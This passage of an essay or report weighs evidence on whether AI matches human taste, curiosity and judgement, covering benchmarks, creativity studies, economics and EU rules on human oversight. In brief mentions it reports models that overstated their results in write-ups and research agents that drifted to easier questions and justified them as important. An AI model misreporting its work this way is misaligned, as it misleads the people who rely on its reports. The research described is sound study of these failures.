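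To test whether AI agents' unusual approaches were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers score 192 AI proposals and human papers without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. However, the comparison was not well blinded, since the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, and the human researchers had already found out whether their approaches worked.

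Most of the six models were also small or cheap. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest marks from reviewers, so resemblance to the 2026 papers is a poor measure of quality, at least for comparing models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution, but not for expected success.

Inventing something that works better than what exists is an even harder test, and it has a clear standard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully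 solve the task.

This result is compatible with Sherburn's because the models were held to different standards. Sherburn's models competed against individual experts with a fixed budget. Epoch AI's had to match one of the best methods a whole research field had recently produced, which few individual experts could do on demand either. The evidence suggests that AI is still well short of the best a field can do, but at least as good as a strong researcher at working through a problem someone else has set, and most people with research jobs are closer to that level.

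### Prose and design

The best evidence on writing comes from an experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues. They asked 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing, and three AI models, to produce short passages in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. They then had 28 expert writers and 131 members of the public compare the passages without knowing which came from AI. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the experts preferred the human passage in about 83% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passage 62% of the time. The members of the public tended to like the AI's prose even before the fine-tuning.

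The team published this in two papers, one in 2025 about copyright and one in 2026 about what counts as good writing. Both describe the same 50 authors, and the 159 readers in the first are the 28 experts and 131 others in the second, so the papers should count as one experiment.

The extra training seems to have worked by removing the model's bad habits. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages written before the training and 3% of those written after it, and clichés became rarer. The training typically cost about $81 per author. As with the journal tiers, the weakness experts had spotted was in models that had not had extra training.

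The experiment tested much less than a writer's whole taste. The passages ran to a few hundred words, and each fine-tuned model imitated the taste of an author the researchers picked. The models didn't have to decide what was worth writing about or hold a reader's interest for 300 pages. Most of the human writers also hadn't trained to imitate famous authors. The result does undermine the common, comforting belief that trained readers can always tell human prose from a machine's. Some of the experts said afterwards that preferring the machine's prose had shaken their confidence in their own judgement.

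In design, the evidence is about judging and is less advanced. The 2026 benchmark AesEval-Bench tests whether models that can read images can judge graphic designs on twelve aspects of appearance, identify which part of a design is at fault and mark exactly where it is. General models fell clearly short, and fine-tuning improved them. But an AI model guided by people produced most of the training labels, so the improvement partly reflects how well one model learned another's judgements.

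Anyone building a test of taste has to decide whether popularity counts. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) describes a benchmark in which experts choose the option that is better crafted, more coherent and better suited to the brief. They must ignore how widely each option spread, how many followers its maker has and how much controversy it caused. Their task is closer to an art director's work than counting clicks is. But a company that pays for design may care more about clicks, which are also far easier to collect and train on than experts' opinions.

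### What is the human standard worth?

All these tests compare machines with human opinion, so they depend on people agreeing with each other, and often people don't. Researchers measure agreement between independent judges with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when the judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies that put the kappa for academic peer reviewers at 0.17. With four equally common grades, two people grading at random agree 25% of the time, and two reviewers with a kappa of 0.17 agree about 38% of the time. The 48 editors and board members had a kappa of 0.047, equivalent to agreeing about 29% of the time.

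The safety researchers did no better before discussion, when they agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, close to a coin toss. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only judgements that a researcher felt strongly about after the discussion, which the models didn't have, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This filtering is sensible for a test, because an unclear answer can't show that a model is wrong. But the 77% describes researchers only on pairs where somebody was confident, not their ordinary judgement of proposals.

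Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Talking can fix both problems. In 23% they made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work on other models, which an experiment could in principle settle. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment would settle.

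Reviewers who often disagree can still reach a useful verdict together. If each reviewer's opinion reflects both insight and a passing mood, averaging many opinions cancels out the moods. The junior researchers in management were right 31.7% of the time individually and 40.8% by majority vote, with about 21 votes per pitch. A model trained on thousands of editorial decisions benefits in the same way, as did Goldberg's formulas, which outperformed the clinicians they copied. But averaging can't remove a prejudice that all the reviewers share, and a model trained on their decisions will learn it too.

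A record of success also reflects luck. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the titles and the bands' names. Others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. In those worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among visitors choosing alone, and different songs won in different worlds. Songs that visitors liked when choosing alone rarely did very badly, and songs they disliked rarely did very well, but the others could finish at almost any rank. One song that ranked 26th among visitors choosing alone came first in one world and 40th in another.

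Scientists can see how often a paper has been cited, so citations probably snowball too. If they do, some papers are highly cited partly through luck, like the song that came first in one world, and a judge trained on citations is learning partly from that luck. This limits how accurate such a judge can become, and it makes 82.7% rather impressive, because nobody can predict luck from a title and an abstract. The judge must be predicting the part of citations that isn't luck, which includes fashion as well as quality.

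Weak agreement among people makes it harder to show either that AI has learned taste or that people have a taste AI lacks. If an AI matches the judgements of people who contradict each other, that proves little. Employers who want to hire for taste have the same problem, because two interviewers may well disagree about who has it. Hume's "joint verdict" of good judges depends on the judges mostly agreeing, and in the research fields studied here they do so only on the clearer cases.

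### Sameness

A machine could match the average good judge on every pairwise comparison and still produce too little variety, which becomes noticeable only when many people use it. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Any one of these would be acceptable in a poem, but 1,250 poets would have come up with more than two ideas. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many different models, and found that the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did.

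Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, found that models share preferences in research too. They gave eight models 80 project descriptions, each with two possible next steps, one that the project's own researchers had recommended and one borrowed from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders and chose the researchers' step both times on 45% to 67.5% of pairs, depending on the model. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair in one order chose the researchers' step 61% of the time. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the models consistently preferred the borrowed step. If the models had departed from the researchers' choice independently, at their average rate, that would have happened on about 11. Some of the borrowed steps may have been better, but the models repeatedly preferred to scale a method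 up or apply it more widely where the researchers had wanted to improve the method or put it to use.

Training helps explain the sameness. In the tournament of four ideas, A gets the highest reward, so the generator writes more ideas like A. The reward doesn't favour ideas that differ from the others. After many rounds, the generator keeps writing the kind of idea the judge ranks highest. Models from different companies also learn from much the same text and similar ratings.

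Developers and users can make AI-generated ideas more varied. When Zhong and colleagues let agents choose their own topics, one model's ideas scored 17 out of 100 for variety in one field, where the human papers scored 85. Assigning the agents topics and showing them one another's proposals raised that model's score to 53 and that of another model, K2 Horizon, from 49 to almost 85. A program assigned the topics in proportion to how often each appeared in the literature, so variety doesn't always require a person with taste.

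Human taste becomes more valuable economically when AI makes people's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to each other. When every competitor has access to the same good ideas, a different good idea is worth more. Being different is not enough, however. In Zhong and colleagues' study, reviewers gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper.

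People who think taste will stay human respond to all these results by arguing that good taste sometimes anticipates judgements that others haven't yet made, which a machine can't learn from past ones. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon, France's official art exhibition, rejected Édouard Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, now among the most admired paintings of its century. A model trained on the Salon's earlier choices would have rejected it too.

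Standards change, and models trained on old ones become less accurate. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from 2025 onwards, it scored 46.7%, against 58.3% for a model trained on recent articles. The first model rated too many pitches as exceptional, because the top journals had become harder to get into. It still scored higher than the editors' majority vote, and retraining on newer articles fixes the problem until standards change again.

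The reply is also weaker where results can be measured. AlphaGo could depart from the record of human play because winning a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Sherburn's models also get a score after each experiment. Where the only test is whether people eventually like something, a machine has to offer it to them and wait, as Manet did, but a company with millions of users can run that test every day on many variations at once.

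The remaining part of the argument applies to very few people. The Salon's jurors were human experts, and they rejected the painting. Most people learn their taste from the record, as the machines do, and the few who are ahead of it are hard to tell at the time from people who are simply wrong. The same jury rejected thousands of other works in 1863, and hardly anyone remembers them.

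## Is AI curious?

Since 1990, some programs have sought out new information for its own sake, so AI was curious in a limited sense long before today's chatbots. It is less clear whether current language models are curious. Much career advice assumes that AI will answer questions and people will keep asking them.

### A reward for learning

Curious programs learn by reward. Like other programs of this kind, they earn points for something their designer wants, such as winning a game, but they also earn points for finding things out. One part of the program predicts what it will see after each action, and another part picks the actions that earn the most points.

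The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes an early version of artificial curiosity in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008). In 1990, he built a program whose reward equalled the size of its prediction errors. A large error means the program has met something it hasn't learned to predict, so the reward sends it to unfamiliar places.

A program rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck on something it can never learn to predict. If a television shows static in which each dot is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best prediction for any dot is 0.5. That prediction is always wrong by 0.5, so the reward stays at 0.5. If a second screen shows a fixed pattern, the program's error on it might start at 0.5 and fall by 0.1 with each look. From the second look onwards, the static gives the larger reward, so the program keeps watching it.

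Programs rewarded for surprise can be distracted by random events, which researchers call the "noisy TV" problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and had it change channel at random when the program acted. The programs learned the maze far more slowly with the television there, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

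Schmidhuber's repair, in 1991, was to reward the program for improving its predictions.

| | Static | Learnable pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error at each look | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Reward for surprise | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Reward for progress | 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

Static now earns no reward, because the program's error is the same before and after each look. The pattern earns 0.1 a look until the program has learned it, and then nothing, so the program moves on as if bored. Schmidhuber points out that a dark room is as dull as static, because there is nothing to learn from either. He thinks people choose music in a similar way, avoiding both songs they have just heard ten times and songs so strange that they sound like noise.

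Measuring progress is harder than the table suggests, because a single look is a noisy measure of how much a program has learned. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same picture, and the rest showed a new random picture at every visit. A program that had learned nothing and guessed 0.5 for each of the 200 dots in a picture would have an error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the program rewarded for surprise had an error of 7.11 on the unchanging cells, so it had learned practically nothing. Rewarding progress from one look to the next reduced the error to 2.94, but a program that wandered at random did better, at 2.35.

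The researchers' own method did best, with an error of 1.86. It estimates how low the error in each place can go and rewards the program with the difference between that and the current error. The reward for static is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the reward for a pattern that the program can learn perfectly is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 at first. The grid is tiny and has no obstacles, which helped the random wanderer. Still, the experiment shows that a program can distinguish what it has yet to learn from what cannot be learned.

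### Investigating or sampling

Language models work differently. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that today's language-model agents, which take actions such as running code and see the results, explore without being curious. Schmidhuber is one of the team, so it is natural that their standard comes from his line of work. They set five conditions for a curious agent:

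1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they are likely to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once.
5. In open-ended work, it decides for itself what to investigate.

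An agent can be curious about a subject that someone else has chosen without meeting the last condition.

They give the example of an agent studying a new material. An exploratory agent produces many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its notes. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that best tells them apart. If two hypotheses both predict that the material melts at 300 degrees, melting it would not help to choose between them. If only one predicts that it conducts electricity, testing it with a battery and a bulb would show which hypothesis to reject.

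Amayuelas and colleagues say current agents only sample, because training fixes a model's internal numbers and they don't change during use. A developer can make the answers more random, generate twenty and keep the best, or give the model documents to read. These methods change which answers come out, but not how the model turns a given text into a prediction.

One of the three objections they answer is that a model does learn from the text in its context window, since its predictions often improve as the text grows. They accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that nothing makes the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that what it has learned disappears when the text does. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that this kind of learning can't in general supply the reward for progress without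 bias, although it can in simpler settings, such as choosing which experiment to run next when one experiment doesn't affect another.

Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that an agent can interact without learning. They cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, in which Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents were working. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, the agents saw a note offering the full solution in over 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. On a set of command-line tasks, they found the planted file about 80% of the time and opened or ran it in 37% to 50% of attempts.

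Some agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, and the experiment can't easily rule that out. But inattention probably explains part of the result, because one model used the file in 37% of attempts when allowed to reason for longer, up from 11%.

Further training does change a model's internal numbers, but Amayuelas and colleagues argue that this training usually happens before anyone uses the model, too early to help the model choose its next experiment.

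Some experimental systems come close to meeting the conditions. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language, looks for observations that the hypotheses predict badly, and revises the list. AutoDiscovery records how strongly a model believes a hypothesis before and after an analysis of real data, then pursues the lines of inquiry that change the model's beliefs most. People chose WorldLLM's environment and AutoDiscovery's datasets. But if a few research teams can already build agents that act in order to learn, the lack of curiosity in ordinary chatbots is weak evidence that AI will never have it.

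The five conditions are a proposal about how to use the word "curious", and the requirement to retain what is learned seems too strict. A man with severe amnesia who keeps asking what is behind a door can't retain the answer, but most people would call him curious. The requirement to act in order to learn is more convincing, because it distinguishes a nurse who goes through the shift records from one who happens to see them. Researchers can also test for it without looking inside the model, by offering an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task, one of them more informative, and seeing which it takes.

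### Choosing goals and asking questions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions needed two or four ingredients in the right order. After some practice, players had 144 turns. On each turn they chose a potion, tried a recipe and saw whether it worked. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes. The people earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so their efforts to learn came largely from interest. Each model played the game 50 times in text form.

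| | Right recipe during play | Right recipe in the surprise test | Chose the same potion as last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one easy recipe and kept making it. Both had a median test score of 17%, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Claude also stuck to one potion, usually the first on the list, and rarely learned how to make it. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, switched potions more often than people do but learned little.

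The experiment shows that success during play can hide a lack of exploration. GPT-5 looked more than twice as good as the people during play, but not on the test. The experiment doesn't show that language models can't explore, since Gemini learned nearly every recipe and easily beat the average person.

The repetition may also have been a sensible reading of the instructions. If the aim is to make potions, a player who knows one recipe should keep using it. People had the same incentive but mostly moved on, perhaps because making the same potion a hundred times is dull. Schmidhuber's reward for progress would also have pushed a program to move on, since repeating a recipe it already knows earns no reward.

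The experiment also used a toy game, and Molinaro and colleagues say their findings still need confirming in realistic settings. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Prompting models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's test score to 32% and Qwen3's to 38%. The researchers also gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, more reasoning and the same web version that people had played. It scored 18% in the test and repeated its previous choice 84% of the time. So newer models don't necessarily explore more, although GPT-5.4 may have had trouble using the screen.

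Another sign of curiosity is asking questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that chatbots asked users in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it invited the user to explain, examine an assumption or consider alternatives, such as "What assumptions are you making?" Questions such as "Would you like me to continue?" did not count. Between 17% and 28% of the questions counted as curious, depending on the collection.

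Those are shares of the questions asked, so they don't show how often a chatbot asks anything. Much of the data comes from older models, and in one collection people wrote the chatbot's side. There is also no measure of how often a human adviser would ask such questions, so these figures can't show whether the rate is low.

Part of the explanation may be that users don't want to be asked questions. Borah and colleagues showed 50 people a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question as replies to the same message. They mostly preferred the direct answer, but more often picked the curious question as the one that would keep them thinking. Developers who train models on users' preferences would therefore tend to train curious questions out, even if the models could ask good ones.

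Borah and colleagues describe what chatbots do and make no claim about an inner state. A chatbot's questions can help a user think, as a paid consultant's can, but whether it asks them doesn't show whether it is curious.

### Who will gather new information?

In the IMF article *The Human Edge* (Peña, 2025), the economist Pablo Peña expects language models to run short of new information. He calls the point at which they have absorbed everything people have recorded "peak data". After that, he argues, their answers can improve only if people discover more, which makes human curiosity a complement to AI.

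Peña compares this with a result about financial markets by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. Somebody has to do the research, because if prices already reflected all information, no investor would pay to gather any, and prices would then stop reflecting it. Peña also argues that a language model trained on everything recorded up to 1939 could not have written the Beatles' "Yesterday", because it would know nothing of the songwriters' lives. He points out that a model can summarise studies of how to reduce gun violence in Chicago but doesn't design, fund, run and evaluate a new programme.

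The Beatles example shows that new things depend on new information, but not that a human must collect it. No person in 1939 could have written "Yesterday" either from what was then known about its songwriters.

The financial comparison also doesn't show who gets paid. Grossman and Stiglitz argue that investors do research only if they can profit from it before prices reflect what they learned. If language models absorb each new finding and give it to everyone almost at once, the person who made it may earn very little. Society could badly need curious people and still pay them poorly, unless universities, governments or firms pay for discovery in advance.

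AI can now produce some of the new information itself, which is the most direct reply to Peña. The version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself made its own data. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested this on research where agents have no score to measure their progress. Du and Chung gave teams of six agents the main question from each of three recent machine-learning papers and the equipment needed to study it, but no internet access. One question was whether a game-playing program plans ahead even though nobody designed it to. The agents chose their own lines of inquiry, ran experiments and read one another's results.

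On average the agents recovered 62.7% of the papers' findings, while other systems with the same computing time for experiments recovered between 14% and 21%. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, but the other systems used the same or similar models and did far worse, so memory probably explains little of the result. Du and Chung also gave the agents two questions with no original paper to match. Some of the agents' findings closely matched ones that human researchers published after the models' training data ended, and the agents proposed a new explanation for one puzzle.

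Left to themselves, the agents tended to drift towards easier questions and then justify those as important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the tendency to search where the light is good. They countered it with a supervising agent that held the others to their chosen direction, and regular prompts to consider whether human researchers would care about the work. On the planning question, removing both measures cut the share of findings recovered from 75.8% to 57.9%. Even with both in place, the agents spent considerable effort on directions that people found uninteresting. They recovered the smallest share of findings, 41.9%, on the task that left them the most freedom.

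Peña's claim that models don't run new studies is therefore out of date for experiments that take place entirely on a computer. It still holds for his Chicago example. An agent could design the programme, perhaps a good one, but somebody would have to fund it, persuade the city and work with the people involved, and those jobs depend more on money, authority and trust than on curiosity.

### Does curiosity have to be felt?

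Berlyne and Loewenstein thought of curiosity as an uncomfortable feeling, like an itch, but Schmidhuber's programs have a numerical reward instead. He defines the reward without reference to consciousness, which he treats as a by-product of a system's attempts to describe its own history compactly. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the reward guided the program much as the feeling guides a person. The program went where there was something to learn, stayed while it was still learning, and then moved on. Finding things out doesn't seem to require feeling anything, at least in a world that simple.

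A person's curiosity usually comes with other motives, though. The nurse who spends an evening on the shift records wants to solve a puzzle, but she also doesn't want her patients to fall. A program rewarded only for learning progress would get as much reward from learning the pattern of the ward's floor tiles, if the tiles were equally easy to predict, because its reward doesn't depend on whether something is worth learning.

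A designer could add points for importance, but then the designer has decided what is important. A language model could help because it has been trained on a great deal of what people have written about what they care about. Du and Chung's prompts relied on this, with partial success. Agents seem to lack a reliable sense of which questions matter, and researchers often disagree about that.

The feeling of curiosity is useful to people because it makes them work without pay or instruction, as the nurse did. That matters less for a machine, which will keep working as long as someone pays to run it.

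### Who sets the question?

Agents can now carry out a study without anyone giving them a question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) set up an agent that lists possible questions, checks them for common faults, gets criticism from a different model, picks one and writes a paper. All five runs in the reported series produced a finished paper without human advice on the research. Across these runs, the agents considered 77 questions in nine fields. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near conference workshop standard.

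The instructions did contain one or two sentences about where to look, and in 13 earlier trial runs the agents' questions had changed a lot when such sentences changed. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, one model asked mostly about AI and research practice (16 of 19 questions in one run). When the instructions suggested social problems that could be studied with open data, 14 of another model's 15 questions were about social problems, and it chose to study chemicals in drinking water. These weren't controlled comparisons, because Fujimura also changed the models and other parts of the instructions between runs.

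Two of the trial runs suggest what happens when an agent gets little direction. One agent, whose only subject was computer science, came up with 15 questions, 7 of them about storage, compression and similar limits it was working under. In the first run, the instructions named no field and gave no method for choosing a question. The agent thought of two, both in mathematics, picked a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

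Human researchers also work within limits that others set. Doctoral students often get their questions from supervisors, who often choose theirs according to what funders will pay for. But a person without instructions usually still has interests, which come from a life of wanting and noticing things. Fujimura's agent had training but no such history, and a single sentence could redirect it.

Whoever writes that sentence is like Goldfarb's manager, who chooses tools for a whole organisation. In an afternoon, one person can set a thousand AI agents to work on drinking water.

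## Would people be wanted for these tasks even if AI did them better?

Employers and customers might still want people to ask questions, judge and choose even if AI did all three better. The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what work would be left for people if machines outdid them at everything. He gives three reasons why some would remain, which he calls limits to automation: leaving people idle would be wasteful, some customers would prefer a person, and many people think a human should make certain decisions. He thinks each limit has an important weakness.

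### The slower judge

Suppose a person can make 2 judgements or write 4 drafts in an hour, and an hour of computing produces 100 judgements or 1,000 drafts of the same quality.

| | Judgements an hour | Drafts an hour | Drafts given up for each judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Computing | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

Suppose a machine judges 50 times faster than a person and drafts 250 times faster. In the time each takes to make one judgement, the machine could write 10 drafts and the person could write 2. A firm has one hour of each and needs two judgements. If the person makes them, the machine can spend its whole hour drafting, and the firm gets 1,000 drafts. If the machine makes them, it has time for 980 drafts and the person adds 4, for 984 in total. The firm therefore gets more drafts when the person does the judging, even though the machine judges faster. Economists call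 this comparative advantage, and they also use it to explain why a country imports goods that it could make more efficiently itself.

The result depends on how fast the person and the machine do each task. Suppose a new model makes 800 judgements an hour and still writes 1,000 drafts. It now gives up 1.25 drafts for each judgement, fewer than the person does, so the machine should judge and the person should draft. The switch in this example comes at 500 judgements an hour. The person is as good a judge as before, but the firm now wants her for the routine work that career advisers tell people to leave to AI. Comparative advantage therefore leaves people the work that machines are relatively worst at, and that can change with the next model.

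It also protects very little pay. The person's two judgements an hour would take 72 seconds of computing, so no employer gains by paying her more per hour than those 72 seconds cost. If computing costs £50 an hour, she can earn at most £1 an hour. For her to earn £15, computing would have to cost £750 an hour, which could happen only if it were very scarce. If the machine judged twice as fast, the most she could earn would halve. A firm would also have to recruit and manage her, which could easily cost more than 72 seconds of computing.

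Susskind accepts this, and in some of his models wages fall to zero as the set of tasks left to people shrinks. Other economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, have described better outcomes, but these depend on the economy continually creating new tasks that suit people.

### Preferring a person

Chess is Susskind's best example of a preference for people. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human player can now compete with the best programs. Yet chess has become more popular, because its followers want to see what a human mind can do. Very few players make a living from it, however.

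Researchers can separate a preference for people from an opinion about quality by showing the same work under different labels. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people paintings that were all made by AI, randomly labelling each one as made by a human or an AI. People rated the supposedly human paintings higher for beauty, profundity and worth. Their attitudes to AI affected the gap in profundity and worth, so it may shrink as people get used to the technology. But C. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar (2023) found that people judged pictures labelled as human-made to be more creative after seeing pictures labelled as AI-made, so the spread of AI art could raise the standing of human artists.

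The effect on writing is smaller than public debate suggests. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people and found that readers rated creative writing about 6% lower when they believed an AI had produced it. A penalty of that size could decide between two stories of similar quality, but readers would still prefer AI stories that were clearly better. Publishers may also accept a slightly lower rating for a story that costs them almost nothing.

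The preference for human work has no effect when readers can't tell who did the work. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) gave readers poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. Readers correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and they liked the AI's poems more. They rated poems lower when told that an AI had written them, even if a person had.

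European law will supply some of the missing labels. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Readers will not notice the mark unless a program looks for it and displays the result. If work labelled as human-made sells for more, some sellers will use the label dishonestly.

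The preference for a person over a machine should be strongest in care. For a 2019 study, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. Of those told that a doctor would make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those told that a computer would, although both groups were given the same accuracy figures. The researchers attributed the gap to a belief that a machine will overlook what is unusual about each person. That is a doubt about quality, so a machine that visibly took account of each patient might remove it.

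A preference for human sympathy seems harder to remove. In nine studies with 6,282 people, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave participants AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them, and the difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants valued a reply less when they suspected that the human had used AI. These results fit Susskind's distinction, since a machine may understand that someone is grieving, but many people also want the listener to feel something.

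Yet quality can outweigh even this preference. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) compared replies written by AI with replies written by people, including trained crisis responders. Readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when they knew which were the AI's. Those readers were judging replies to other people's troubles, and a person in distress may care more about who is listening. Neither set of experiments followed anyone for months, so they can't show what happens once people are used to an AI confidant.

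On this evidence, the preference for people is real but usually modest, and it doesn't protect all three abilities equally. It protects taste when buyers care that a person did the choosing, as collectors of an artist's work often do. But customers who pay extra for hand-brewed coffee want a person at the counter, who may have no unusual taste in coffee. Curiosity gets some protection from people who admire how a discovery came about. The physicist Leonard Susskind (no relation to Daniel) finds Einstein's work beautiful partly because it began with observations that a child could understand. However, a patient taking a new drug is unlikely to care whose curiosity led to it.

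### Decisions a person ought to make

Some people object to machines deciding prison sentences, however well they do it, and Daniel Susskind lists several reasons for this view. Some philosophers, following Kant, think that a machine can only copy moral judgement. Others say that only a human can be responsible for an outcome. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas points to the solidarity between a judge and a defendant, who are both capable of reasoning about what they do.

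An argument of this kind is secure only if it doesn't depend on results. Suppose human judges convict one innocent defendant in 50 and a machine convicts one in 1,000. Among 10,000 innocent defendants, the human judges would convict 200 and the machine 10. Anyone who insists on human judges has to accept 190 more wrongful convictions. Some people would accept this, but Susskind expects such cases to test their commitment to human judges as machines improve.

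Many arguments for keeping people mix the two sorts of reason. Han (2026), in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era*, argues that teaching can't be divided into separate tasks, because what a teacher learns from marking affects how she explains things next week. Han adds that AI markers undervalue good work that goes beyond the text and overvalue tidy but shallow answers, which better models could fix. Han also argues that nobody can fully specify how people learn, but human teachers can't either, and machine learning doesn't need a full specification. Better marking would not answer Han's remaining argument, that teachers are accountable to their pupils through a relationship.

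Software can't be held accountable the way a person can, by losing a medical licence or going to prison. But a company can pay damages for what its software does, so compensating victims does not by itself require a person to make each decision.

### What the law required in late 2026

One of Europe's two main rules for keeping people involved in automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, such as refusing a loan, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. If a company relies on either of these, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to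 intervene.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule. Under its proposal, a company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made the same decision. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), a draft that member governments discussed in May 2026 kept the "right not to be subject" wording and moved this clarification into the law's explanatory notes, which are not binding. Barczentewicz, whose think tank had submitted comments on the bill, thought the clarification was useful and regretted the move.

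EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The German report *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives February 2027 as the likely date. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form in early December 2026.

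The other rule is the AI Act's duty of human oversight. Developers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee them. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

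These duties were due to start for such uses in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Both rules create work for human reviewers, but legislators have spent a year loosening or delaying them, so a career that depends on them is at risk from political as well as technological change.

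### The argument among AI companies

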